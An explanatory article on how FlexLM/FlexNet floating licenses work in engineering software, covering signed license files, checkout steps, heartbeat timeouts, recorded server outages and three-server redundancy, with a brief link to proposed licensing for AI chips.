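# Floating license servers, dongles and license borrowing in engineering software

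## How engineering software is licensed over a network

Companies that design chips, simulate engines or draw machine parts often run their engineering software on their own computers. Since the late 1980s, vendors have sold licenses that allow a set number of copies to run at once until a certain date. A license management system enforces those terms after the vendor has handed over the software, on customer-owned machines that sometimes have no connection to an outside network.

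People who design licenses for AI chips face the same question, because under some proposals a chip would stop computing unless its owner kept obtaining new signed licenses. They can draw on nearly four decades of experience with signed permissions and expiry dates in engineering software, where some customers wanted to get around both.

### Node-locked and floating licenses

A node-locked license permits a program to run on one machine. It contains a host ID, an identifier such as a network card's address, which the licensing software compares with that of the machine it is running on. Some vendors use the number from a dongle, a small hardware key, because users can fake certain machine identifiers. If the vendor sets no limit on how many copies run on that machine, the program checks the license itself, without a server.

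Each floating license allows one copy of a program to run at a time, on any machine that takes the license from a shared pool. The pool is kept on a license server, usually another of the customer's own computers. Taking a license from the pool is called a checkout, and returning it is called a checkin. PTC, which makes CAD software, lets any machine set up as a client check out a license until all the purchased licenses are in use, according to a post on its user forum.

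Licensing by simultaneous use suits expensive tools that each person needs only occasionally. Suppose twenty engineers each need a routing program one hour in ten, independently of one another. On average two of them want it at once, and the chance that five or more do is about 4 percent. Four floating licenses therefore serve the twenty almost as well as twenty node-locked copies would. Shortages are more likely near a deadline, when everybody wants the same tool in the same week, but the saving is still large. Although the vendor sells fewer licenses, it can charge more for each shared one, and few firms would have bought a costly program for every person who opens it one hour in ten.

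A machine can check a node-locked license by itself, because all the information it needs is in the license and the machine. Floating licenses limit simultaneous use across many machines, so they need a server to count how many are running the program.

### FlexLM and its owners

This section uses FlexLM, now called FlexNet Publisher, as its example. In JTB World's *FLEXlm is now 20 years old* (2008), its developer, Matt Cristiano, recalls that he began writing it in February 1988. GLOBEtrotter Software's *FLEXlm Versions*, an appendix to the product's manual, lists the first release in 1988 and the first widely used version in February 1990.

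A second firm, Highland Software, sold the product in its early years. In a reply on a mailing list for Sun administrators, the consultant Hosain (1994) wrote that GLOBEtrotter had developed the program, sold Highland the exclusive marketing rights, and had recently recovered them through a legal settlement. Some later accounts treat the two firms as joint developers.

Macrovision, a copy-protection company, bought GLOBEtrotter in 2000. In 2008 it agreed to sell its software business to an affiliate of the private equity firm Thoma Cressey Bravo for about $200 million. The business was briefly called Acresso and became Flexera Software in 2009. Its Revenera division has sold FlexNet Publisher since 2020. Cristiano founded a competitor, Reprise Software, in 2006. Reprise says he did so because his earlier product had grown rigid.

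GLOBEtrotter Software claimed over 2,000 software vendors as users in *Welcome to FLEXlm*, a manual for versions up to 7.0, though this is the seller's own count. The design has lasted, and Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide* still has chapters on the same server process and the same kinds of line in the license file.

### The license file

The vendor puts the terms of sale into a license file, which is plain text. The example below is for a customer of Tarn, an imaginary vendor of chip-design software.

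```
SERVER lic01 a4bb6d1207fe 27000
VENDOR tarnd
USE_SERVER
INCREMENT route  tarnd 5.000 31-dec-2026 4 ISSUED=05-jan-2026 SIGN="<...>"
INCREMENT timing tarnd 5.000 permanent 10 ISSUED=05-jan-2026 SIGN="<...>"
```

The SERVER line identifies the machine that holds the pool. The VENDOR line identifies the vendor daemon, a background process that counts and grants one software maker's licenses. Each INCREMENT line describes one feature, a software function that Tarn sells separately. The division between what the customer may edit and what only Tarn may set follows Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023).

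| Entry | Meaning | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| `lic01` | Network name of the license server | Customer |
| `a4bb6d1207fe` | Host ID of the license server | Vendor |
| `27000` | Port for first contact with the server | Customer |
| `tarnd` | Name of the vendor daemon | Vendor |
| `USE_SERVER` | Leaves validation of each checkout to the daemon | Customer |
| `route`, `timing` | Features on sale | Vendor |
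| `5.000` | Version of the feature that the license covers | Vendor |
| `31-dec-2026`, `permanent` | Expiry date, or none | Vendor |
| `4`, `10` | Copies that may run at once | Vendor |
| `ISSUED` | Date of issue | Vendor |
| `SIGN` | Signature over the terms | Vendor |

Tarn computes the signature from the data on the INCREMENT line and the host ID on the SERVER line. If the customer changes the 4 to a 40, or substitutes the host ID of a second server, the signature no longer matches and the licensing software rejects the line. Tarn therefore does not need to keep the file secret. GLOBEtrotter told administrators that they could move and copy it as much as necessary, since a copy grants no licenses to a machine with a different host ID. This assumes that only the vendor can produce a valid signature.

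Customers add licenses by adding lines to the license file. If this customer bought three more routing licenses on the same terms, Tarn would send another INCREMENT line with a 3 in it, and the daemon would offer seven. If the new line covered a different version, the daemon would count its licenses as a separate pool. Licenses listed under an alternative keyword, FEATURE, do not add up, because the daemon reads only the first FEATURE line for any given name. A file may also contain three SERVER lines, for three servers that act as one.

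Optional license terms can change how copies are counted or where the software can run. `OVERDRAFT` allows a stated number of copies beyond those the customer has bought, so that work can continue when demand is high, and a separate reporting tool records the excess. `DUP_GROUP` defines what counts as one copy. For example, a vendor can specify that a second window opened by the same user on the same machine and display uses no additional license. Another term restricts a feature to either physical or virtual machines.

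Tarn can also replace terms it has already issued. A line containing the word `SUPERSEDE` cancels every line for the same feature with an earlier issue date. The cancellation takes effect only once the customer's server reads the license file that contains it, and a customer who would lose something has no reason to install that file. The expiry date on the original line therefore sets the revocation lag, the longest time a user can keep working after the issuer decides to withdraw permission. For `route` in the invented file, the lag is up to 360 days, from 5 January to 31 December. For `timing`, which is permanent, the lag has no limit.

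### One checkout, step by step

Two kinds of process run on the license server. The first, lmgrd (for "license manager daemon"), is generic. It starts the vendor daemons, restarts them if they fail, and directs incoming programs to the right one. Revenera also offers a version with a web interface that does the same job, as its *License Server Manager “lmadmin”* explains. The second is the vendor daemon, and a company that uses tools from five vendors on this system needs five of them. The counterpart on the user's machine is a client library, licensing code that the vendor has built into the program.

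GLOBEtrotter's manual breaks a checkout into six steps. For an engineer opening Tarn's router they run as follows:

1. The client library finds the license file and reads the server's name and port from it.
2. It connects to lmgrd on that server and names the vendor daemon it needs, `tarnd`.
3. lmgrd replies with the machine and port where `tarnd` is listening.
4. The client library connects to `tarnd` and requests a license for `route`.
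5. `tarnd` looks in its memory for a free license and sends back a grant or a denial.
6. The client library enables the feature or blocks it.

A program gets a license only if one is free, the signature matches its line in the license file, the server has the host ID given in the file, and the expiry date is in the future. According to Flexera, if the file has a `USE_SERVER` line, the program uses only the SERVER lines above it and leaves validation to the daemon. Without that line, the program also has to read the feature lines itself. GLOBEtrotter recommended `USE_SERVER` for floating licenses, and Flexera recommends it because it speeds up checkouts.

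After a grant the connection can stay open and carry heartbeats, periodic messages showing that the other side is still there.

In step 6, the daemon denies a request by sending a message over the network, which cannot by itself stop the program from running. Code on the engineer's own machine has to act on the denial. The daemon therefore counts licenses centrally, but each copy of the program enforces the limit locally.

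### Four licenses and a fifth user

The invented license file allows four copies of `route` to run at once. By 9.40 four engineers have the program open, and `tarnd` holds an entry in memory for each of them. At 10.05 a fifth engineer starts the program. Steps 1 to 4 succeed as before, because the signature is valid, the host ID matches and the license does not expire for months. At step 5 the daemon finds that all four licenses are checked out and sends a denial.

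The vendor determines what the fifth engineer sees next. Many programs could show an error and close. Sun, the workstation maker, instead put users of its WorkShop programming tools in a queue. If Tarn had written `OVERDRAFT=1` into the line, the fifth copy would have run and the usage reports would have shown the excess.

At 10.30 one of the four engineers closes the program. The client library checks the license in, the number in use drops to three, and the fifth engineer's next attempt succeeds. Five people have used the program that morning, but never more than four at once, so the customer has kept to its terms without Tarn having to monitor its use.

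The customer's license administrator can change who gets refused a license by writing an options file, which the daemon reads. The file can reserve licenses for named users, machines or groups. If the administrator had reserved one routing license for a project leader who was out that day, the daemon would have refused the fourth engineer at 9.40 even though a license was idle. The administrator can use the file to divide the four licenses in any way, but not to add a fifth, because Tarn's signature covers the number of licenses.

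### Who controls what

Nearly all the machinery in this example belongs to the customer. The customer chooses the license server, starts and stops lmgrd and the vendor daemon, and owns the engineers' machines and the network between them. The logs of who used what are files on the customer's disk, and the software uses the customer's clock to check whether 31 December has passed. The host ID in the license file also comes from the customer. An administrator reads it from the server, usually with a small utility, and sends it to the vendor, who returns a signed license file containing it.

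Tarn has some influence through the daemon and client library it wrote, which work as designed as long as the customer leaves them alone. After delivery, however, both programs run on somebody else's computers, and Tarn controls only the signing key and the contract.

The customer needs a new signature from Tarn's key to renew an annual license, add a fifth seat, or move the pool to a replacement server when the old one dies, because a different host ID invalidates every line in the license file. Each time, Tarn can refuse or ask questions before signing. Between signatures, Tarn has no technical control over the customer's use and relies on the contract, which lets it demand payment or sue for overuse if it finds out.

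Some vendors offer a second way of storing licenses, which Flexera calls trusted storage. The license is a record in an encrypted store, locked to a combination of the machine's identifiers, and the customer obtains it from the vendor's activation server. The customer can also return a license or repair a damaged record through that server. On a virtual machine, the license stops working if any one of the identifiers changes, which prevents a customer from multiplying licenses by cloning the server. It also stops working if an honest customer changes an identifier while moving the virtual machine to new hardware, so Flexera advises administrators to keep a copy of the machine's configuration.

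Neither method requires a constant connection between the customer and the vendor. A license file is a few lines of text and can arrive by any route. Trusted storage transactions normally run over a network, but Flexera notes that people can carry the messages by other means where there is none. A site without internet access can therefore run floating licenses indefinitely on its own internal network, and the vendor only has to sign a new file when the old one is about to expire.

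## What happens when a program loses its license server

A program with a floating license can run for a year without any contact with the vendor, but it needs the customer's license server the whole time it is open. Suppose a network switch fails when an engineer at the customer of Tarn, the imaginary vendor, is six hours into a routing job. The routing program can no longer confirm that it has a license, and the vendor daemon cannot detect whether the program is still running. Rules that Tarn set in advance determine how long the program keeps trying to reconnect and when the daemon may give the engineer's license to someone else.

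### Two heartbeats

After a checkout, the client library sends regular heartbeats to the vendor daemon, which acknowledges them. On the license server, the daemon exchanges separate heartbeats with lmgrd, the generic process that started it. According to Revenera, this traffic continues even when nobody is using the software. If the heartbeats between the client library and the daemon fail, one copy of a program loses its license. If those between the daemon and lmgrd fail, the daemon shuts down, and every user of that vendor's tools loses the server. Servers in a redundant group also send heartbeats to one another, which a separate setting controls.

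The table gives the FlexNet Publisher defaults. The vendor can change the first five in the program it ships.

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Check interval | Time between a program's heartbeats | 120 seconds |
| Retry count | Attempts to reconnect after a failed heartbeat | 5 |
| Retry interval | Time between those attempts | 60 seconds |
| Exit handler | Code that runs when the last attempt fails | Closes the program |
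| Server-side timeout | How long the daemon holds a license after the last heartbeat | 2 hours |
| lmgrd timeout | How long the daemon runs without a heartbeat from lmgrd | 300 seconds |

The retry count comes from sample code that Revenera publishes for vendors. The retry interval comes from a developer in the forum thread *Network connection issues*, who kept the default settings and counted one attempt a minute.

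Vendors cannot make a program check its license server as often as they like. In *Timeout when communication to license server is lost*, Daniel (2008) asked why his program took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to time out when he had set a check every 20 seconds and a single retry after 10. The only reply said the likely cause was that the library ignores any interval below 30 seconds and normally stays at 120.

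Even with the right settings, a program detects a broken connection only after a delay. According to a forum reply to nihalkumar in *Check-in in case of crash or force shut down*, at each check the library sends a new heartbeat if the previous one was acknowledged and tries to reconnect if it wasn't. If the connection breaks just after an acknowledgment arrives, the library still sends another heartbeat at the next check and detects the break only at the check after that. Detection therefore takes between one and two intervals, or two to four minutes at the default, which matches the developer's tests in *Network connection issues*. With five reconnection attempts a minute apart, a program can run for up to about nine minutes after losing the server.

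### When the daemon takes a license back

The daemon can detect that a program has gone through heartbeats or, more quickly, through the program's network connection. A forum member, nihalkumar, had turned automatic heartbeats off and was puzzled that when one copy of the software crashed, another could start at once. Another member explained that each program keeps a connection open to the license server. When the program dies, the connection closes, and the daemon usually releases the license immediately. *FLEXnet license server operation*, part of the manual for the widely used simulation program Abaqus, also describes immediate return as the normal case.

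If someone cuts the cable or the engineer's whole machine crashes, nothing closes the connection. *FLEXlm* (2026), a support note from the compiler maker TASKING, tells administrators to free the license by hand after such a crash. Otherwise the daemon holds it until the server-side timeout expires, by default two hours after the last heartbeat.

Revenera suggests that vendors shorten this timeout, using a formula:

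```
timeout = (2 x check interval) + (retry count x retry interval) + 1 minute
```

In Revenera's example, the program checks every 30 seconds and retries twice, 30 seconds apart. That gives 60 + 60 + 60 seconds, or three minutes. The first term matches the longest time the program can take to detect the break, and the second is the time it spends trying to reconnect. By the end of the three minutes, the program should have either recovered or run its exit handler. With the default settings, the same formula gives 240 + 300 + 60 seconds, or ten minutes, which is a twelfth of the default timeout.

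The program has to stop before the daemon releases its license. If Tarn's daemon released the license after five minutes while the disconnected router ran for nine, another engineer could check it out, and five copies would be running on four licenses. A two-hour timeout prevents that overlap, but it can leave a license idle for nearly two hours. With a short timeout, such as Revenera's three-minute setting, a program that is out of contact for longer has to check out its license again, and by then a colleague may have taken it. Two developers in *Network connection issues* asked why the default was as long as two hours but got no answer.

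Administrators can set a different timeout for programs that are still connected but idle. IBM sets it to two hours by default for its Rational programming tools, so the two timeouts are easy to confuse. Cadence's *Error Messages and What to Do about Them*, a manual for chip-design tools, gives a minimum of one hour. Siemens recommends a shorter inactivity timeout to customers whose licenses stay blocked after a VPN session breaks.

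An administrator can also release a license by hand with a utility called lmremove. Cadence advises against this because it can orphan the license, leaving it unavailable to a legitimate user until the administrator restarts the server. According to the Abaqus documentation, lmremove does not have the intended effect on analysis jobs. Revenera's *Resolved issue vendor daemon crashes when LM_A_LINGER configured with TIMEOUT/TIMEOUTALL* describes a fault in automatic reclaiming in versions 11.19.4.1 to 11.19.6.0, where taking back one idle user's license could crash the daemon for everyone. This happened only with programs that the vendor had set to hold a license for a while after use.

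### What the program does next

The exit handler runs on the engineer's machine, but the vendor decides what it does. According to Revenera's *How to make sure application stops working when dongle is removed*, the standard handler on Windows shows an error message and ends the program once the user closes the message. A vendor can replace the handler with its own code or take over the heartbeats entirely. Revenera's sample code marks the point where a reconnection has failed with the comment "respond as appropriate to your license policy".

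Vendors handle the loss of a license server differently. Abaqus' *What if the job or session loses contact with the FLEXnet license* describes a state of "suspended animation". Esri's *Is it possible to reconfigure a connection to the License Manager* (2020) covers the older desktop version of ArcGIS, a mapping program. In *Network license seat*, a user, Clair A, asked the staff of FlexSim, a program that simulates factories and warehouses, how much warning she would get.

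| Software | After it loses the server | How the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| Abaqus | Suspends the job and keeps trying to reconnect | When the server returns. There is no time limit by default, and the shortest a customer can set is 60 minutes |
| Cadence chip-design tools | Warn twice, then block after the third failed attempt | When the program has regained all its licenses |
| ArcGIS, from Esri | Shows an error, then tries again two minutes after the user closes it, up to five times | When the server returns. Otherwise Esri advises checking the license server and the network |
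| FlexSim, as told to Clair A | Checks every five minutes and shows a warning if a check fails | The program closes about a minute later |

A program fails closed if it stops working when it cannot check its authorization, and fails open if it keeps working. Any of these programs fails open at first, in the sense that it can run for some minutes between checks without a server. Abaqus, FlexSim and the Cadence tools then fail closed, but the effect on users differs. A suspended Abaqus job can continue once the server is back, but it still occupies its machine while it waits, and on a shared cluster it can use up its allotted time. FlexSim users lose any work they have not saved by the end of the final minute. Cadence's manual lists a separate error in which the session exits, so some of its tools evidently do not wait.

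Clair A suggested that FlexSim, instead of closing when it loses the server, switch to its limited Express mode, as it already does when a user returns a standalone license. A FlexSim developer first replied that the licensing software killed the process and FlexSim could not change this. After checking the documentation more closely, he corrected himself and said that FlexSim could change the behavior but preferred to keep the well-tested default. He added that with custom handling, one copy of the program might appear to take several licenses, which is hard to explain to a customer, and more copies might run than the customer had paid for.

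His second reason applies to every vendor, because the customer controls the network. If Tarn's router ran indefinitely without a server, a customer could exceed its four licenses by disconnecting machines already running the program. The software cannot distinguish that from a broken switch, so Tarn must treat both the same way, and honest customers lose work when their equipment fails. For planned work away from the network, many vendors offer borrowing, which sets the length of the absence in advance.

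According to *License management parameters* in the 2025 Abaqus manual, jobs that lose their license connection try to reconnect indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. Users do not always see this behavior. *Abaqus license server*, a forum post by someone working over a VPN, reports that every analysis longer than five hours ends with a message that the connection is lost and the program is "now exiting". A second post, *Abaqus interruption*, asks how to resume a simulation that stopped when the license connection dropped. Both are anecdotes, and neither gives the settings in force. An administrator may have set a time limit, or the jobs may have run under another licensing system, since Abaqus no longer uses FlexNet by default.

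### One program, two licenses

The FlexSim developer's first worry, a single copy that takes several licenses, is a fault that Revenera has documented. Revenera reproduces it with one client machine, one license server and a network cable:

1. A program checks out a license, and the server's status report shows one in use.
2. Someone unplugs the client's cable for at least one heartbeat, normally two minutes. The heartbeat fails, and the client library abandons its connection. The daemon receives no message about this and goes on counting the license as in use.
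3. Someone plugs the cable back in. The library opens a new connection and requests the license again. Because the connection is new, the daemon grants a second license.
4. The user closes the program. The library returns the second license but has no record of the first, which is still in use on the server an hour later.

If a program held several licenses before it lost the connection, all of them stay checked out on the server. Revenera writes that such a license stays checked out forever. But the developer in *Network connection issues* whose program used the default settings saw the license become available again after two hours, which is what the server-side timeout would produce.

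At Tarn's customer, three engineers might be using the router when one of them moves a laptop from a cable to Wi-Fi. The server then counts four licenses in use, so the daemon refuses the next engineer even though only three people are working. If all four licenses were already out, the daemon would refuse the laptop, because its earlier checkout would still hold one of them. The developer who started the thread described much the same problem. After a network problem lasting about a minute, his program could not use its license until the server's 15-minute timeout had passed. His customers ran batch jobs of 10 to 12 hours, which did not recover on their own from a failed heartbeat. Another developer's customer took a laptop off its docking station, which ended the program and left its licenses locked.

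Revenera fixed the fault in version 11.18.3.0, released as 2021 R4, but the fix takes effect only after the vendor sets `ls_server_override_client_tcp_timeout` and rebuilds its daemon. The daemon then uses this timeout instead of the one the program supplies. With Revenera's example value of 300 seconds, it checks in licenses from broken connections after five minutes. As Revenera describes it, the fix clears up the abandoned license but does not stop the program from taking a second one, so the count can still be too high for those five minutes. A customer whose vendor has not rebuilt the daemon still has the old behavior, however recent its server software is.

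Before the fix, a vendor could shorten the timeout in its program, but that meant updating every engineer's machine. The administrator could instead change how the server's operating system tests idle connections. In Revenera's example, the operating system waits 600 seconds and then sends three probes a minute apart, so it closes a dead connection after about 13 minutes. The change affects every program on the server machine, and Revenera considers it safe where the license server is the only important program there.

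### A license server that stops after sleep

The daemon's heartbeat with lmgrd can fail even when both processes run on the same machine. When a computer goes to sleep, both processes freeze while the clock keeps advancing. If more than 300 seconds have passed since the last heartbeat when the computer wakes, the daemon can exit. The licenses are still valid, but engineers can't check any out until the daemon is running again. Revenera tells administrators never to let a license server sleep. In a separate note, it tells them to stop Windows from powering down the network adapter and to configure Windows to restart the license service after a failure.

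OriginLab's *Lost connection to lmgrd*, a support page for a data-analysis program, reproduces a log of such a shutdown. The log shows a limit of 300 seconds and an elapsed time of 16,528 seconds, or about 4.6 hours. OriginLab says the cause is probably a firewall between the server and its clients. It seems more likely that the daemon's machine was asleep, because the daemon should otherwise have exited soon after the limit passed.

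### Outages on record

Universities and public research centers post notices when their license servers fail. These notices are the best records available, but none includes the number of jobs or working hours lost. The only evidence from firms is anecdotal.

Some outages have ordinary causes and last a few hours at most. On 29 June 2012 a power cut at the European physics laboratory CERN took down two FlexLM servers, leaving users of Ansys, Cadence and Matlab without service from 8:02 until about 11:00 (CERN, 2012). FAS Research Computing's *License servers down* records 49 minutes at Harvard when users might have been unable to get licenses for Matlab and two other programs, but gives no cause. UC San Diego's *Scheduled Downtime for ITS License Servers* (2026) lists three hours of planned downtime in March 2026 to move the university's license servers to a different virtual-machine system.

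Outages last longer when the customer needs something from the vendor. In October 2019 the machine that served licenses for LS-DYNA, a crash-simulation program, failed at the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC). Staff had a new server but also needed a new license file from the vendor, and OSC (2019) expected getting it to take a couple of days. Service returned after about 24 hours.

OSC's *License Server Status* lists 54 interruptions at the same center between July 2016 and July 2022. About two-thirds lasted less than an hour, and many came from routine work such as installing a new license file. The longest affected STAR-CCM+, which simulates fluid flow. It was unavailable for three and a half days, from midnight on 27 November 2017 until 11:30 on 30 November, and the center gave license renewal as the reason. The midnight start suggests that the old license expired before the new one was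 in place. Another renewal had made the program unavailable for about two days that September. The stated causes are imprecise, however, since the log lists the LS-DYNA hardware failure as system maintenance.

Updates to the licensing software have also caused failures. MathWorks' *Why does the MLM crash with the error* (2024) describes a Matlab license daemon that failed and restarted every one to two hours after an administrator installed a newer version of FlexNet. *License server down intermittently* (cying, 2024), a post on PTC's forum, is one of the few accounts from a firm. The firm's daemon had been failing on and off for weeks before staff traced the problem to an update.

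A license system can also fail at the vendor. Ransomware hit MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, on 18 May 2025. According to MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), customers could activate licenses in its online License Center again on 28 May, and the company declared the center fully restored on 5 June. The scivision.dev blog post *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025) says that the outage affected people's ability to start Matlab at all, because its default licensing had relied on the company's servers for about five years. A customer with a current license file on its own server did not need those systems from day to day, but would have needed them if its license had expired or its server had failed during the outage.

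A licensing company's service can fail in the same way. On 25 September 2025, a Revenera cloud service that software vendors' customers use to activate licenses stopped working for eight and a half hours. Revenera's *Major outage* (2025) attributes the failure to its cloud supplier's infrastructure.

Some vendors are now moving the license server off the customer's premises. Since July 2025 the University of Illinois has obtained its Abaqus research licenses from a cloud service run by the program's maker, Dassault Systèmes. The university's *Abaqus Research Changes for DSLS license manager Instructions* specifies a connection delay below 350 milliseconds and packet loss under 5 percent. Abaqus' *FLEXnet network licensing* states that the older FlexNet system required uninterrupted communication with the server throughout an analysis. If the cloud service has the same requirement, a long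 job at Illinois can now stall because of a fault off campus, either in the internet connection or at Dassault.

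## Three-server redundancy and the two-of-three rule

When a customer keeps all its floating licenses on one server, a single hardware failure makes them all unavailable. FlexNet Publisher therefore allows a customer to run three license servers as one, called a triad. The triad has a single pool of licenses and grants them only while at least two of the three servers are in contact. The third server and the two-of-three rule are meant to stop customers who could otherwise use spare servers to multiply their licenses.

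### Primary, secondary and tertiary

Suppose Tarn's customer has grown and now pays for 20 copies of the router. To set up a triad, it sends Tarn the host IDs of three servers, and Tarn returns one license file with three SERVER lines:

```
SERVER lic01 a4bb6d1207fe 27000 PRIMARY_IS_MASTER HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL=20
SERVER lic02 5c260a91d3b8 27000
SERVER lic03 90e2ba4f6617 27000
VENDOR tarnd
USE_SERVER
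INCREMENT route tarnd 5.000 31-dec-2026 20 ISSUED=05-jan-2026 SIGN="<...>"
```

The customer puts a copy of the file on each machine. The order of the lines makes `lic01` the primary server, `lic02` the secondary and `lic03` the tertiary. One server at a time is the master, which grants all the licenses and writes the logs, according to Revenera's *Overview of Three-Server Redundancy*. If the primary fails while it is the master, the secondary takes over.

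The tertiary server never becomes master because any two of the three servers include either the primary or the secondary, which can take that role. If both of those are down, the tertiary is alone and cannot grant licenses. Siemens' *How to set-up a redundant triad license server?* explains that the third server is there only to establish the quorum, the minimum of two servers in contact.

The `PRIMARY_IS_MASTER` keyword makes the primary server master again as soon as it is running and in contact with another server, according to Revenera's *Using Other Capabilities with Three-Server Redundancy*. Without the keyword, a secondary that has taken over stays master after the primary recovers.

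Vendors differ on how many servers a triad needs to start. Siemens and MathWorks' *What are redundant servers, how do I generate a license file* (2025) both require all three at startup, although two are enough afterwards. Ansys' *License Management Guide* (2026) requires only two, but warns that startup can take up to five minutes.

A server that stops receiving heartbeats from both of the others shuts down its vendor daemon, so that it cannot grant licenses. `HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL` controls how long it waits first. The default is 20 seconds, but the real timeout is longer:

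```
timeout = (3 x setting) + (setting - 1)
```

With a setting of 20, this gives 60 + 19 = 79 seconds. The customer can change the setting without invalidating Tarn's signature. Revenera's main documentation gives 120 as the highest setting, but *Latency among nodes in a triad (3 Server) Licensing Setup* gives 30, with 120 as the limit on the resulting timeout. The lower figure is probably correct, since a setting of 30 gives a timeout of 119 seconds.

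When the master fails, each program loses its connection, and its client library opens a new one to the secondary, according to Revenera's *Comparing Redundant Server Setup With Three Independent Servers*. A program with the default settings tries to reconnect for about five minutes, so it should normally find the new master in time to avoid closing. But engineers waiting in a queue for a license lose their places because the servers do not share the queue, according to Revenera's *Queued Licenses Are Not Transferred to Secondary Server*.

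Triads also take more work to run. Each copy of lmgrd in a triad can manage only one vendor daemon, according to Revenera's *Troubleshooting Tips and Limitations for Three-Server Redundancy*. A company that wants triads for five vendors' tools on the same three machines must therefore run fifteen copies of lmgrd, five on each machine.

### How 20 licenses could become 60

All three servers hold the same license file, and Tarn's signature is valid on each. Without the two-of-three rule, any one server could grant 20 licenses by itself.

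IBM's *Redundant Servers*, a copy of a FlexLM question-and-answer list from about 1995, explains how a customer could exploit this. The customer would request a license for three servers and put each on a separate network. No server would receive heartbeats from the other two, just as if they had failed, so each would become master. Tarn's customer would have 20 licenses on each network, or 60 in total, for the price of 20.

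Under the two-of-three rule, a server isolated from the other two refuses every request, so a customer who isolates all three has no licenses. If the customer isolates just one, the other two still grant 20 licenses and the isolated one grants none. Three servers cannot form two separate groups of two, so the customer cannot keep a second pool running. At most, an isolated master might keep granting licenses for the 79 seconds before its daemon shuts down.

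Revenera's *Three Server Requirement for a Redundant Server Configuration* gives the same reason for the rule, which is that dishonest users may cut the license servers off from one another while leaving them connected to the engineers' machines. A broken network switch can separate an honest customer's servers in the same way. The rule does not stop a customer from building a second set of machines with the same host IDs, but a single license server has the same weakness.

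Two servers would not be enough. If either could grant licenses alone, the customer could separate them and have 40 licenses. If both had to be in contact, the failure of either would stop licenses from being granted, and the customer would be better off with a single server. Four servers would need three for a majority, so they could lose only one, the same as a group of three. Five could lose two, but Revenera supports only three, for simplicity. If several regulators jointly signed a license for an AI chip, they would also have to decide how many of them must sign.

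### How much a triad improves availability

Let *a* be the probability that any one server is up at a given moment, and assume that the servers fail independently. The probability that all three are up is *a*³. The probability that exactly two are up is 3*a*²(1 − *a*), because any one of the three could be the one that is down. The triad grants licenses in both cases, so the probability that it is working is:

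```
a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 3a² − 2a³
```

If each server is up 99 percent of the time, the triad is up 99.97 percent of the time. Over a year, a single server would be down for about 88 hours and the triad for about 2.6.

Once one server has failed, the other two must both stay up, which has a probability of *a*², or 98.01 percent. An outage is then about twice as likely as with a single server. The FlexLM list that IBM hosts makes the same comparison and therefore recommends triads only for sites with an administrator who can restore a failed server quickly. Siemens tells customers to have a full-time administrator maintain the triad.

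A failure in a triad is also easier to miss. Engineers complain within minutes when a customer's only license server fails, but when one of three fails, everybody can keep working, and the administrator may not find out for weeks unless the servers are monitored. If slow repairs reduced each server's availability to 90 percent, the triad would be up only 97.2 percent of the time, which is worse than one promptly repaired server at 99 percent. To match that single server, each member of the triad has to be up about 94 percent of the time.

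A customer that replaces any of the three machines needs a new license file from the vendor for the whole triad. A triad would probably have kept LS-DYNA available during the Ohio Supercomputer Center's 24-hour outage of the program in 2019, but it would have had no spare server that day.

These figures are also too optimistic because servers at one site do not fail independently. Siemens requires all three servers to be on the same local area network, where they may share a switch or a power supply. The 2012 power cut at CERN took down two license servers at once, enough to stop a triad. Revenera and Ansys warn customers not to keep the license file on a shared file server, because its failure would disable all three license servers. Even if each server has its own copy of the file, all the copies expire on the same day.

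Suppose half of each server's 1 percent downtime comes from causes that affect all three at once. The triad is then down about 0.51 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year instead of 2.6. The customer could put the servers in different buildings to avoid some of these shared failures, but the heartbeats would then travel over longer and often less reliable links.

### Dividing the pool

Independent servers can also give a customer some protection. Tarn would issue two license files, each for 10 copies of the router and each with a different server's host ID. The engineers' machines would list both servers, and the client library would try them in order. The servers don't need a quorum, because each has only its own 10 licenses whether or not it is in contact with the other, so the customer gains no extra licenses by separating them.

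The table compares the two arrangements for 20 licenses, again assuming that each server is up 99 percent of the time and fails independently.

| | Triad | Two independent servers with 10 licenses each |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses left after one server fails | 20 | 10 |
| Licenses left after two servers fail | 0 | 0 |
| Licenses left if all servers run but lose contact with one another | 0 | 20 |
| Chance that all 20 are available | 99.97% | 98.01% |
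| Chance that none are available | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The better choice depends on how many licenses the customer needs at once. If it seldom uses more than 10, two independent servers give it enough licenses 99.99 percent of the time, slightly better than a triad and with less administration. If 18 engineers use the router every afternoon, the failure of either server leaves eight of them without a license.

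Dividing the pool also causes problems for programs that need several licenses. According to the list that IBM hosts, a program that has taken one license from a server must, by default, take the rest from the same server. It can therefore fail to get a license that is free on the other server. MathWorks' *Can I configure MATLAB to utilize multiple licenses from multiple license servers?* (2010) confirms that MATLAB cannot use add-on toolboxes from two servers at once.

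Vendors disagree about which arrangement to use. Ansys recommends independent servers in its 2026 guide and marks the triad as "not recommended". For its optics products, however, Ansys' *Floating triad redundant license model overview* describes the triad as suitable for large installations, preferably ones that have run a triad before. TotalView is a debugger for parallel programs, and its *FNP License Three-Server Redundant Triad* recommends the triad in most cases. Dividing the license pool among servers would limit how many processes a customer could run from any one server.

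Other vendors support triads without clearly preferring them. Dassault Systèmes' *Redundant FLEXnet license server configurations* offers Abaqus customers both triads and independent servers but calls the triad an advanced use. Revenera also supports both. Its *Ensuring License Availability* gives load sharing as the advantage of independent servers, and having only one version of the license file to manage as the advantage of a triad.

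Some customers consider running one license server on a virtual machine that can move to other hardware. In *Is anyone using the solidworks flexLM license TRIAD*, Barry described a firm with 100 licenses for the CAD program SolidWorks, sometimes with 80 in use at once. He expected each hour of outage to cost many thousands of dollars. The firm bought three physical servers for a triad, then learned it would also need three dongles, which its single server did not require. Barry asked whether one virtual server would be better.

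### When the servers lose contact

A triad can stop granting licenses even when all three servers are running if the connection between them fails. A list hosted by IBM discouraged customers from placing the servers far apart, since missed heartbeats could cause "blackout periods". *Redundant License Server Model*, an older Autodesk manual page, is stricter. It requires all three servers to be on the same subnet and rules out slow or erratic connections.

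Revenera sets no official limit on the delay between servers. Its *Redundant Server Triad Configuration Continuously Loses Connection* describes a triad that kept disconnecting without an error message and gives delay on a new, untuned network connection as one possible cause. It suggests giving the traffic higher priority and sending smaller packets. For busy networks, Revenera recommends a longer heartbeat interval.

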